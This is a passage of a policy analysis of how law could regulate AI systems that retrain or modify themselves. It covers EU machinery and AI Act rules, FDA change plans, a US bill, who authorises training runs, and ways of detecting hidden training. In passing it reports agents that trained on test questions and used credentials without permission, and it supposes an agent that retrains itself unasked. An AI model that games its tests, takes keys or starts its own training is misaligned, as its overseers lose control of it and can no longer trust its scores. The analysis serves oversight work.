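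The drafting history gives a slight hint. *The interplay between the new Machinery Regulation and artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) described a proposed amendment that would have limited the law's coverage of AI to systems "capable of evolving during regular operation". The final text omits those words. Lawmakers may have wanted a wider scope or thought that the recital about software incapable of learning made the same point.

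The difference matters most for a manufacturer that retrains its product. Suppose the maker of the camera system collects recordings from its customers' factories, trains a new version each quarter and sends it out as an update.

| Camera system | If only learning after sale counts | If any machine learning counts |
|---|---|---|
| Follows rules that programmers wrote | Not covered | Not covered |
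| Learned before sale and then stays fixed | Not covered | Covered |
| Gets quarterly updates that staff train on factory recordings | Unclear | Covered |
| Updates its own weights in the factory | Covered | Covered |

The narrow interpretation leaves it unclear whether developer retraining is covered. The broad one covers it, but also covers systems that never learn from use, so neither draws the line exactly at learning from use.

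Official guidance has not settled the matter. The bodies that carry out the independent assessments have published a note on these components in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). It explains that an assessor examines only the embedded system, not the whole machine, but it does not define the term. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that a guide to the Regulation is forthcoming and will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters of its guide by 11 November 2026, but the drafters had not yet fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions.

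The Regulation also requires control systems to prevent changes to settings or rules "generated by the machinery or related product or by operators", including during a learning phase, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. This applies whether a person or the machine made the change, but harmless changes remain lawful. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution.

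The AI Act's duty on feedback loops should eventually apply to machines too. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half before then, manufacturers may have to follow only the Regulation's own provisions on learning.

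### What the line would catch and what it would miss

A ban based on this view would stop chatbot companies' routine training on consumer conversations, Cursor's live training, and repairs such as the one that stopped Composer from making invalid tool calls. OpenAI's fix for GPT-4o would still have been legal, because restoring an old checkpoint involves no training.

Such a ban would stop some training that has only a weak feedback loop. When Google's reviewers read a Gemini conversation and write a better answer, the user's question comes from the log, but the model learns to imitate the reviewer's text. The model's habits then have little influence on what it learns next, except through their effect on what users ask. A rule based only on where the data came from would treat this the same as training on the model's own best-rated answers.

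The line would also not cover loops that bypass deployment logs. A company can pay people to rate a model's answers before release, and those raters may like flattery as much as users do. If the company collects new ratings for each version, the same arithmetic applies. Users can also post a model's answers on public forums, and the company can later collect those pages to pretrain the model's successors. It is doubtful whether such pages count as records of use, and the company may be unable to tell who or what wrote them.

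The rule's most awkward gap is that it can miss agents that start their own training. An agent could invent programming problems, solve them, keep the solutions that pass its tests and fine-tune itself on those, without using any conversations with users. Most people would call this self-modification, and the model's outputs would shape its next weights more directly than when any chatbot is retrained on its conversations. To cover such agents, lawmakers would have to extend the rule from records of use to any training data that the model helped to produce. The rule would then also cover much of the synthetic data that companies now use in training.

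## The case for judging the change instead of its cause

Some existing laws judge an update mainly by what it does to a product, whoever or whatever started it. Applied to the coding assistant, this approach would treat the engineer's adapter and the assistant's adapter alike, because they contain the same numbers. Both updates would be lawful if the new adapter made the assistant write better code and no more likely to write malicious software, and both would be unlawful if it made the assistant more likely to do so, regardless of the engineer's approval.

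A rule that judges the change itself is easier to apply because an inspector can test a checkpoint without knowing its history. It also covers some harmful updates that the other approaches would allow. Suppose an engineer buys a set of examples of how to break into computer networks and trains the assistant on them. A person started and approved this update, and no deployment logs went into it, so neither a rule about approval nor a rule about learning from use would forbid it.

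### Why size is a poor measure

The size of an update is easier to measure than its effect, so regulators may be tempted to use size instead. The European Commission does this in its guidelines for general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider, the AI Act's term for the company responsible for a model, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

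Few fine-tuning runs would come near it. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If the coding assistant has 100 billion weights and its 1,000 sessions average 20,000 tokens each, two passes over them take roughly

6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^7) = 2.4 × 10^19 operations

If training the original model took 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. The company could train about 140,000 such adapters before reaching it, even though a single one could make the assistant write malicious code.

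Afdideh and colleagues report a similar objection by Hacker and Holweg, that the threshold may miss techniques that change behaviour a great deal with almost no computation. One is knowledge editing, which rewrites a stored fact directly in the weights. The threshold could also catch a long training run that uses a lot of computation but barely changes the model's behaviour.

### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

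The AI Act regulates changes to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by their effects. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality, documentation and human oversight. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed, or if it affects compliance with the requirements and was not foreseen in the first assessment.

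Under the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment. Those documents must cover the planned changes, their expected effect on performance, and the technical measures that keep the system compliant.

Suppose the maker of the hiring software plans to retrain it every month on recent hiring decisions. The maker's documentation sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women.

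| Change to the hiring software | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that stays within the documented limits | No |
| Monthly retraining that pushes accuracy below the minimum, so that the software no longer meets the Act's requirements | Yes |
| An adapter that makes the software recommend which employees to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| An unplanned upgrade of a software library that has no effect on compliance | No, but the provider must document it |

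The answers would be the same if the software started its own retraining, because they depend on what the first assessment covered, the system's purpose and its compliance. Who made the change may still determine who has to pay for the new assessment, since a company that modifies another's system can take on a provider's duties.

The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how strictly assessors will read the plans. Providers would like to describe their future changes as vaguely as possible, for example as "periodic retraining to maintain performance". If assessors accept such wording, almost any update would count as predetermined.

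### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with this approach. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without applying again.

As Ferrario and Hatherley describe the original scheme, a plan had two parts. The pre-specifications set out which changes the manufacturer expected to make, and the algorithm change protocol explained how it would make them while keeping the device safe and effective. Monitoring of the device in real use accompanied both. The FDA's final guidance, which the agency issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, keeps this structure under new names and adds a third part:

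- The description of modifications lists the specific planned changes. It states whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will receive the same change.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

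A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives a hypothetical example. Software in an intensive-care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm at the onset of instability. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining on new patient data to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects real emergencies at least as well. An update that achieves this can go out without a new review. While working on the update, the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and wants to advertise this. Adding that claim requires a new review, because the plan covered only detection.

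The agency has also accepted plans for real products. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance along with a plan for future changes to the software, which helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart.

Outsiders have trouble judging how well the system works. Afdideh and colleagues report that audits found past and current submissions persistently leave out technical details needed to evaluate a model's reliability and how it changes. The FDA may see more than the public does, but a hospital that wants to know how an update may affect its alarm has to trust the agency's reading of the plan.

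### A hundred small losses

Small losses can add up over many updates, as flattery did in the earlier chatbot example. Suppose another chatbot refuses 95 per cent of the dangerous requests in a safety test, and a rule lets each update lose up to 0.2 points compared with the version before it. If every update uses its full allowance, the score after n updates is

95 − 0.2n

After 100 updates it is 75 per cent, a loss of 20 points, though every update complied with the rule. At one update every five hours, the pace of Cursor's Composer, 100 updates would take about three weeks.

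The remedy is again to compare every version with a fixed baseline, normally the version that passed the first assessment. If the rule allows a total loss of one point from that baseline, the first five updates pass and the sixth fails.

A fixed baseline also makes losses easier to detect. Suppose each version is tested on a fresh random set of 1,000 requests. Chance alone typically makes two scores differ by about a point, which would hide a 0.2-point loss from a single update. The loss relative to the original grows with every update, while the effect of chance stays about the same size. After about ten updates, the loss reaches two points and becomes hard to explain by chance.

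The AI Act has a fixed reference point of this kind, since it measures later changes against the initial conformity assessment. But each new assessment moves the reference point. If assessors accept a slightly worse version each time, the drift continues in larger steps.

A fixed baseline can also become too lenient. Suppose later training raises the chatbot's refusals to 99 per cent. It could then fall to 94 per cent without failing under the original rule. The regulator could raise the baseline after a lasting improvement and never lower it. That would suit a safety test better than a test of general performance, where companies often accept a loss in one skill to gain another.

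### Rules built on a finished product

Wilf-Townsend argues that models which change after release would weaken several kinds of AI regulation, because those rules treat a model as a finished product. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which models need the closest attention. If users can add abilities to a model by using it, training compute becomes a worse guide to what the model can do. Each user could also end up with a different model.

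Audits before release have the same weakness. An auditor might find that a model gives little help with biological weapons. A pharmaceutical company or university laboratory then uses it for months, and the model learns some of the missing skills from their work, so the audit is no longer accurate. Users could also wear down the developer's safeguards, deliberately or by accident.

In Wilf-Townsend's example of liability, a developer makes sure that its model does not discriminate by race, a software company retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then uses it every day. Over time, the agent's use unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but probably could not have detected it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. Wilf-Townsend doubts that regulating AI companies as organisations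 would avoid the problem, because their practices before release would matter less if the model kept changing afterwards.

All this supports judging a model by its current behaviour instead of by a certificate from the day of its release. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, for inspection of individual users' copies, or for rules on how developers let their models change. Monitoring each copy could intrude on users' privacy, and software would have to do nearly all the testing. If 10,000 customers each had an adapter that changed weekly, there would be 520,000 updates a year to test.

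Wilf-Townsend presents these as problems for a future in which continual learning works well, and accepts that that future may never arrive or may prove harmless. The argument applies better to systems like MetaClaw, where each user has a separate adapter, than to central retraining, where the developer can test one new version before releasing it to everyone.

### When the score stays the same

Even a careful comparison with a baseline can miss changes that matter to a system's users. Ferrario and Hatherley study update opacity, which occurs when experts cannot explain why a new version of a model responds differently from the old one to the same input.

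Suppose a model checks 100 patients' scans for tumours. The old version gets ten wrong, and the new version gets a different ten wrong. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the answer has changed for 20 patients. A doctor who had learned which kinds of scan the old version got wrong now distrusts the model on the wrong kinds of scan.

Announcing every change would not solve this, since busy doctors would soon ignore the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose that providers decide in advance which qualities of a system matter, such as accuracy, robustness and effective human oversight, and how to measure each. A function then combines the measurements and assigns the system to one of a few levels. In their simplest example, accuracy alone determines the level, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.97 to 0.91 leaves the system at the highest level, while a fall from 0.91 to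 0.89 lowers it a level and calls for action.

The steps are deliberate, because ordinary fluctuations could repeatedly trigger a reassessment if a system's status changed with every small movement in accuracy. The boundaries also stay where the provider fixed them, so they would limit the chatbot's drift in the earlier example. A boundary at 90 per cent would catch the drift at the 26th update, much later than the one-point allowance would, but long before the score reached 75.

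Ferrario and Hatherley would also have users told about changes within a level that affect how far users should rely on the system. They consider the AI Act too coarse for this, because an update can remain lawful and still leave users with outdated expectations. Somebody must still choose the measurements and boundaries for their scheme, and they accept that no single method can settle those choices for every system.

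### Gains outside the weights

A model's abilities can also grow without any change to its weights. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call such improvements non-model gains and warn that they undermine rules based on testing a model before release.

They distinguish three main sources of gains. Inference gains come from letting a model do more computation for each answer. The small model Qwen3-4B matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a method that generates many attempts and combines them. Systems gains come mostly from the software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools including a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gains come from things the developer did not have, such as classified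 data or specialised equipment.

Some non-model gains involve further training. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, and they cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation would have. This is another reason to distrust thresholds based on computation. Like Wilf-Townsend, they warn that continual learning could add to the problem.

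A rule that covers only changes to weights is hard to justify if effects are what matter. Giving the coding assistant a debugger might increase its ability to attack other computers more than any adapter trained on 1,000 sessions. The AI Act partly allows for this because assessments under it cover the whole system, including its software and the arrangements for human oversight. But a rule that covered every increase in ability would extend far beyond self-modification to new tools, better instructions and larger computing budgets, many of which come from customers.

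Goemans and colleagues would keep tests of the model itself. They suggest developers test what a person with given resources could get the model to do within a given time, instead of searching for an absolute limit on its abilities. They would also add monitoring after release and rules for the companies, agents, cloud services and larger systems that use the model.

### The Sanders-Casar bill: no changes during a pause

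The strictest rule that ignores the cause of a change would allow no changes at all. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do this temporarily for the most advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

According to The Standard, the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. If the coding assistant was above the threshold, the engineer's adapter and the assistant's adapter would both be illegal, and nobody would have to measure what either one did.

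Individual review would replace the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies would need a federal charter. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

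An early summary of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently, defined it to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, a company could break the law without changing its model, if adding a cheap adapter would be enough to make the model meet the definition. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to predict the effects of adapters that nobody has trained.

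The bill takes some account of causes. Casar told reporters that it also bans "AI building AI", by which he meant recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the target as models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The sponsors' announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". If an agent does most of the work and an engineer approves it, the case may fit only one of these descriptions.

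A complete freeze is easy to understand and leaves companies little room to argue about test results. But it would also stop repairs. Press accounts of the bill mention no exception, even for fine-tuning a chatbot that turned out to help with bomb-making.

The threshold also excludes most of the experiments in which models already start or supply their own training. If a model with eight billion weights, the size CLaaS used, was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, that took about

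6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations

or about a sixth of the threshold. The pause would not prevent it from retraining itself every hour. This is consistent with the bill's concern about the most powerful systems, but the freeze is a poor fit for anyone who objects to self-modification as such.

Both versions were still in committee in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Original sponsor Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda from the first day.

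### What tests can miss

A rule that judges a change by its effects is only as good as the tests used to measure them. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so a legal duty to pass the company's existing tests would not have stopped the release. Regulators can add a test after each failure, but the next failure may be of a kind that the tests don't cover.

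Rare behaviour is difficult to measure even when the tester knows what to look for. Suppose an update makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 answers, where it used to do so once in 100,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 answers catches even one case is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.10

so nine tests out of ten would find nothing. If the chatbot gives ten million answers a day, dangerous answers would rise from about 100 a day to about 1,000. Monitoring after release could detect this, but only after the advice had reached users.

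The objection also applies to some extent to the alternatives, because an engineer who approves an update usually relies on the same tests. A ban on learning from use does not depend on those tests and prevents some harmful changes without anyone having to recognise the harm, but it also prevents many useful ones.

### Models without a fixed purpose

Medical devices suit this approach because they have limited jobs. The intensive-care alarm either detects an emergency or misses it, and doctors can agree on what counts as an improvement. A general-purpose chatbot helps with homework, legal letters, software and grief, so an update might improve one use and damage another, and nobody could list all the uses in advance. For the same reason, a change of purpose, which triggers a new assessment under the AI Act, means little for a product sold for almost any purpose.

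A regulator could test for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and resistance to shutdown, instead of measuring overall quality. These tests make sense whatever people use the model for. The Sanders-Casar summary describes a similar approach, in which the new department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle. But such a list would not have included flattery, and it would do little for the clients of Wilf-Townsend's insurance agent.

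Companies that build narrower products on a general model are in a better position because they know what their products are for. The maker of hiring software, for example, can set limits on accuracy and bias. If the underlying model changes, the maker can test the new version against those limits before adopting it, as long as the developer announces the change and keeps the old version available until the tests are done.

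### Plans that let a model retrain itself

A plan approved in advance could permit the updates that many people want to prohibit. Suppose the coding assistant's maker submits a plan that lets the assistant train a new adapter whenever it has 1,000 accepted sessions. The assistant may install the adapter if the adapter's score on a test of malicious requests stays within one point of the original release's score. Otherwise, it must restore the old one. Once a regulator accepts the plan, the update during the engineer's holiday is lawful, and so is any later update that follows the plan. The maker would have set the limits of these updates in advance, but not their timing, training examples or resulting weights.

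Someone who thinks only effects matter can accept this, because an engineer's adapter with the same scores would be no safer. The argument is weaker when the assistant can influence the scores. In the PostTrainBench experiments, some agents trained on the test questions. An agent that knew its plan's pass marks could choose examples that improved its results on those tests without making it any safer. The plan would therefore have to prevent the agent from accessing the test questions and replace them regularly.

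The FDA's guidance offers a way to handle this, since a plan must state whether people or software will make the changes. A regulator could accept automatic updates only if they pass stricter tests or stay within tighter limits. Who starts an update would then affect how much evidence the regulator demands, but would not alone determine whether the update is lawful.

The regulator could also measure skill at training models, the ability that makes self-modification most worrying. PostTrainBench already scores this skill. If a plan capped the total rise in that score since the first assessment, an update that pushed the rise past the cap would need a new review, even if an engineer had ordered it and no agent took part.

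## Whether it is possible to tell who started an update

A rule that depends on who started an update works only if people can agree on who started it. That is easy in the coding assistant example, where either the engineer or the assistant did everything. In many real arrangements, staff, users, software and the model each do part of the work, and the part that matters legally may have happened months before the training run.

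### Six mixed cases

The table covers six such arrangements, including CLaaS, MetaClaw and Symbio. Where a company is involved, the default assumption is that its software installs the new weights if they pass a test, unless the table lists something else.

| Case | Who set the trigger | Who chose the data | Who approved the result | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly job: staff set it up once | Staff, who picked the hour | A filter that staff wrote | A test with a pass mark that staff set | Staff, by cancelling the job |
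| Counter: a run starts when enough examples accumulate, as in CLaaS | The operator, who set the minimum | Software, which samples the stored examples | Nobody | The operator, by shutting down the training process |
| Idle scheduler: MetaClaw waits until the user is away | The user, who turned training on, though software picks the moment | Software, which keeps recent conversations | Nobody | The user, by turning training off |
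| Recommendation: the model proposes a run and an employee clicks yes | The employee, on the model's advice | The model | A test, unless the employee also reviews the new weights | The employee, by clicking no |
| Enabled tool: Symbio's model calls for training | The model | Software, which saves the user's corrections | A fixed set of tests | The user, by requiring approval or blocking training |
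| Open instruction: a manager tells an agent to "improve the product", and it decides to retrain its own model | The agent | The agent | The agent | Staff, by withholding access to the training service |

Someone could have stopped the update in every row, so a rule that required only this would allow all six updates. That person's chance to act varies widely. The employee can refuse a particular run, while MetaClaw's user is asleep or in a meeting when the training starts.

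The employee clicks before the run, when the new weights do not yet exist, so the click can authorise the training but cannot approve the result. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, similarly distinguishes between a change that the system proposes and one that it adopts, and notes that people can approve updates that the system generated. If a rule also required human approval of the result, the employee would have to make a second decision after the run.

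### Three tests of who started the run

A court could look for the immediate cause of the training run, the last event before training began. It could look for the last person who authorised that particular run. Or it could accept standing permission, given in advance for a series of runs.

Under one test, the law would prohibit a training run if the model was its immediate cause. Under the other two, it would prohibit a run if nobody gave the required authorisation or permission.

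| Case | Immediate cause | Last person to authorise that run | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly job | A clock: lawful | Nobody: unlawful | From staff: lawful |
| Counter | A counter: lawful | Nobody: unlawful | From the operator: lawful |
| Idle scheduler | A scheduler: lawful | Nobody: unlawful | From the user: lawful |
| Recommendation | The employee's click: lawful | The employee: lawful | Lawful, since the employee permitted the run itself |
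| Enabled tool | The model's call: unlawful | Nobody: unlawful | From the user: lawful |
| Open instruction | The agent's call: unlawful | Nobody: unlawful | From the manager, arguably |

Only the recommendation gets the same answer under every test. The nightly job, the counter and the idle scheduler become unlawful if a person must authorise each run, and the enabled tool becomes lawful if standing permission is enough. The immediate-cause test also depends on its wording. If the law required the immediate cause to be a person, rather than prohibiting it from being the model, the nightly job, the counter and the scheduler would fail.

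The immediate cause is usually the easiest of the three to find, but it can be misleading. Suppose an engineer types "retrain yourself on last month's sessions", and the assistant calls the training service. The engineer ordered the run, but the assistant's call was the immediate cause, so the run would be unlawful under a rule based on immediate cause. Now suppose the assistant adds a nightly training job to the company's task scheduler without being asked. The scheduler is then the immediate cause of each run, even though the assistant initiated the training.

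Looking for the last person to authorise the run works better in both examples and is closest to IDAIS's phrase "explicit human approval". But it is hard to decide what counts as one run. If an employee approves a week of training every Monday, most of the sessions for Friday's run do not exist yet, so the employee is approving a procedure without knowing what it will train on. Lawmakers could require each authorisation to name the starting checkpoint, the exact data and the settings.

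Existing software can enforce approval of each run. Google's Cloud Build, a service for automated software jobs, lets customers mark a trigger as requiring approval. The trigger still creates the job, but the job waits until someone approves it. A company could make its nightly training comply by turning on a setting like this and having an employee look at the request each evening. This would work less well for MetaClaw, because its scheduler is designed to train when the user is not there to respond to a request.

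### How standing permission can shrink to one click

If standing permission is enough, a person needs to have allowed this kind of update only once. In *Symbio*, when the software asks about an action, such as a training run, the user can give standing permission with one click on "Always allow", which applies to all later actions of that kind.

Suppose a user clicks this once, then corrects the agent ten times a day, and every five corrections start a training run. That makes two runs a day, or 730 a year, all permitted by one decision the user made about the first. A user who leaves the settings alone would give permission only by installing the program, because Symbio's software by default asks only about actions with a risk score of at least three, and it gives the model's call for training a two.

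Permission can also outlast the situation it was given for. An engineer might set up a nightly training job for a model that completes lines of code. Two years later the engineer has left, and the same job retrains a successor model that can run commands and send email. The engineer never considered such a model, but the original permission would still make each update lawful unless the law limited the permission's scope.

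Lawmakers could make standing permission expire after, say, three months, or restrict it to a set number of runs, one model and specified data. With enough limits, the permission would resemble the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices, and it would matter much less who started an update.

An open instruction such as "Improve the product" is harder to interpret, because the manager may not have thought about training. It plainly covers rewriting a confusing help page. The instruction is better evidence of permission to retrain if the manager knew that the agent could use the training service and had seen it do so before. If another department had connected the service, the manager may not have known the agent could use it. A written list of what the agent may do would avoid most of this dispute.

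### Job records and credentials

Whichever test the law used, an inspector would need records to apply it, because the inspector could not tell from the finished weights who gave the command. The most direct evidence is a signed job record. The digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a research system for documenting training, engineers submit jobs through a secure interface. A verifier can later check the signatures and the hashes, which are short codes that change if the files they were computed from change.

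Records of training runs tend to describe what happened better than who ordered it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a signed record should tie to a finished model: the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, start and end times, and hashes of the output. The list does not include the person or program that ordered the run.

Sigstore, a system for signing software, comes closer because its certificates have an optional field, Build Trigger, for the event that started a job. The field's example value is "push", which means that new code arrived but doesn't show whether an engineer or an agent pushed it.

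A signature shows which key was used but not who used it. If a coding assistant works with an engineer's key, any training run it starts will look like the engineer's. The company can prevent this by giving the assistant its own key, without permission to start training.

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) proposes a system that separates duties. Scripts or an AI controller may propose changes but have no credentials for the live product. An operator runs approved jobs, an independent evaluator keeps the test questions, and a review board decides whether to release the result. Different identities and storage permissions enforce the separation, so the company does not depend on everyone following the procedure. Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run this improvement loop.

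This arrangement would make an inspector's work much easier, because the inspector could check which identities are able to start runs instead of reconstructing one run from old logs. The inspector would still need to check that the agent cannot get another identity's key, since some agents in the PostTrainBench experiments found and used keys without permission.

### Cloud-provider records

A developer that trains on its own computers also keeps its own records and could alter them. If it rents computers, the cloud company has a separate set of records. AI agents can reach Amazon's AWS through connection servers that AWS manages, including one for SageMaker, its machine-learning service. AWS has begun to label each request that comes through these servers, and customers can write rules that use the label. For example, a company could block labelled requests to start training while still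 accepting its engineers' direct requests.

The label appears only on that route. Customers can also install and run connection servers themselves, as AWS explains in a later post. An agent that entered ordinary commands with an engineer's key would presumably get no label either. The label is therefore good evidence that an agent sent a request, but its absence is weak evidence that a person did. The label also doesn't show whether the agent acted on its own or because an engineer had just told it to, which matters under the test of the last person to authorise the run.

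Cloud records could also help with some personal agents. The Decoder notes that MetaClaw trains through a cloud service and needs no graphics chip on the user's machine. The service's records could show an inspector that a run began at three in the morning. That would suggest a scheduler started it, although the run would still be recorded under the user's account name.

### Tracing checkpoints and finding hidden runs

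An inspector can also trace a checkpoint's ancestry, the sequence of earlier weights and training runs that led to it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer knows the hash of the starting weights and can verify that the provider produced the final checkpoint from those weights with the agreed data and settings.

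*SciCheck* (2026) describes older methods of verifying a training run, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and a verifier reruns parts of the training and compares the results. Later researchers found that a dishonest trainer could construct a false log that passes this check with less computation than honest training takes. Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees, but according to *OVIG* (2026) they still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

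*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a method that uses fewer computing resources. The software computes a compact code for the weights at every update and adds it to a signed chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. A verifier replays a few randomly chosen updates. For a model with two billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The method relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with the protected program that signs the chain.

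The chain can also show whether a particular example was in the training data, so an inspector could check whether a given user's conversation went into a run. This makes it more useful for a rule about learning from use than for a rule about who starts updates. For the latter, it helps mainly by showing when somebody or something has changed the weights outside the recorded process, because the weights in service will not match the end of the chain.

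Such a change can happen without training. Partway through an experiment by Ghifiardi and Rachman, the program serving their models automatically converted two of them to a new file format and switched to different weight files, though no operator had asked for this. The researchers had recorded the files' hashes only at the start, so their first report listed files that were no longer in use. They now plan to record the hash for every response.

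Inspectors could also look for undeclared training. A chip draws power in a different pattern during training than during ordinary use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and distinguished training from ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips already report, such as temperature and memory use, to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine kinds of graphics chip.

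The monitor in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, learns what the declared work looks like in the chip's supply current and raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. It needs no examples of prohibited training. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary model use, typically after three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used a single chip and a small model, so it is unclear how well the monitor would work in a data centre with thousands of chips.

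None of these detectors can show who started a run, but they could support a register that does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators keep a list of the jobs they run, and that a trusted data centre repeat parts of some jobs to confirm them. If the law also required a named person for each training job on the list, an inspector who detected an unlisted run would not have to work out whether an agent had started it, because the run would be unlawful either way.

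The result would still depend on whether the entries were truthful. An employee could enter their own name for a run that an agent had already started, and measuring electrical current would not reveal it.

### Central laboratories and personal computers

These checks work best for a large laboratory, which trains on many expensive chips in a few buildings, has staff whom an inspector can interview, and often needs cloud companies whose records it does not control. Even for such a laboratory, none of the rules examined in the EU, the US and the UK provides an independent technical way to verify that developers have disclosed all relevant training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

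Training an adapter at home takes far less equipment. Symbio runs on an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. In one of its developer's tests, training an adapter for a model with 14 billion weights used up to 8.4 gigabytes of memory and took 1.5 seconds per step. An automatic run has 25 steps by default, so at that speed the training would take about 38 seconds.

Spheron, which rents out graphics chips, estimates that a 14-billion-weight model needs about 14 gigabytes of graphics memory for adapter training with compressed base weights, compared with 174 for training all the weights. On 16 November 2026 it rented out the RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 gigabytes, for $0.78 an hour, so a ten-hour run would cost less than $8. Buying a card is much more expensive after this year's price rises, and The Next Web found one version of the RTX 5090 listed at $4,982. NVIDIA puts the limit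 for a single chip of this generation at about 40 billion weights.

Proposals for international agreements mostly ignore runs of this size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and monitor it above 10^22. They would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each of Symbio's 25 steps processes one example of 512 tokens, the run takes about

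6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (25 × 512) ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 operations

The user could do this nine million times before the total reached the lower threshold.

A proposal to prevent superintelligence can reasonably leave home computers alone. The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) accounts only for large-scale computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, leaves consumer graphics cards out of its analysis, and concludes that hidden facilities become impractical to find as they shrink. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about ten megawatts, while a home computer with one strong graphics card uses around a kilowatt, a ten-thousandth as much.

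A general ban on agent-initiated updates would also apply to home computers, where the owner controls nearly all the evidence. Symbio records the model's calls for training in a security log and refuses to load an adapter that has changed since the software sealed it. These measures protect the owner against accidents and some attacks, but they would not convince an inspector, because the owner can delete the log, change the clock or edit the program. The owner could also lie about whether they or the model started the training.

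Lawmakers could instead regulate the software by requiring makers to ship it with per-run approval turned on. Symbio already has that setting, so its maker would only have to change the default. The owner could still turn it off with a single click on "Always allow".

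## Whether human approval is a real check

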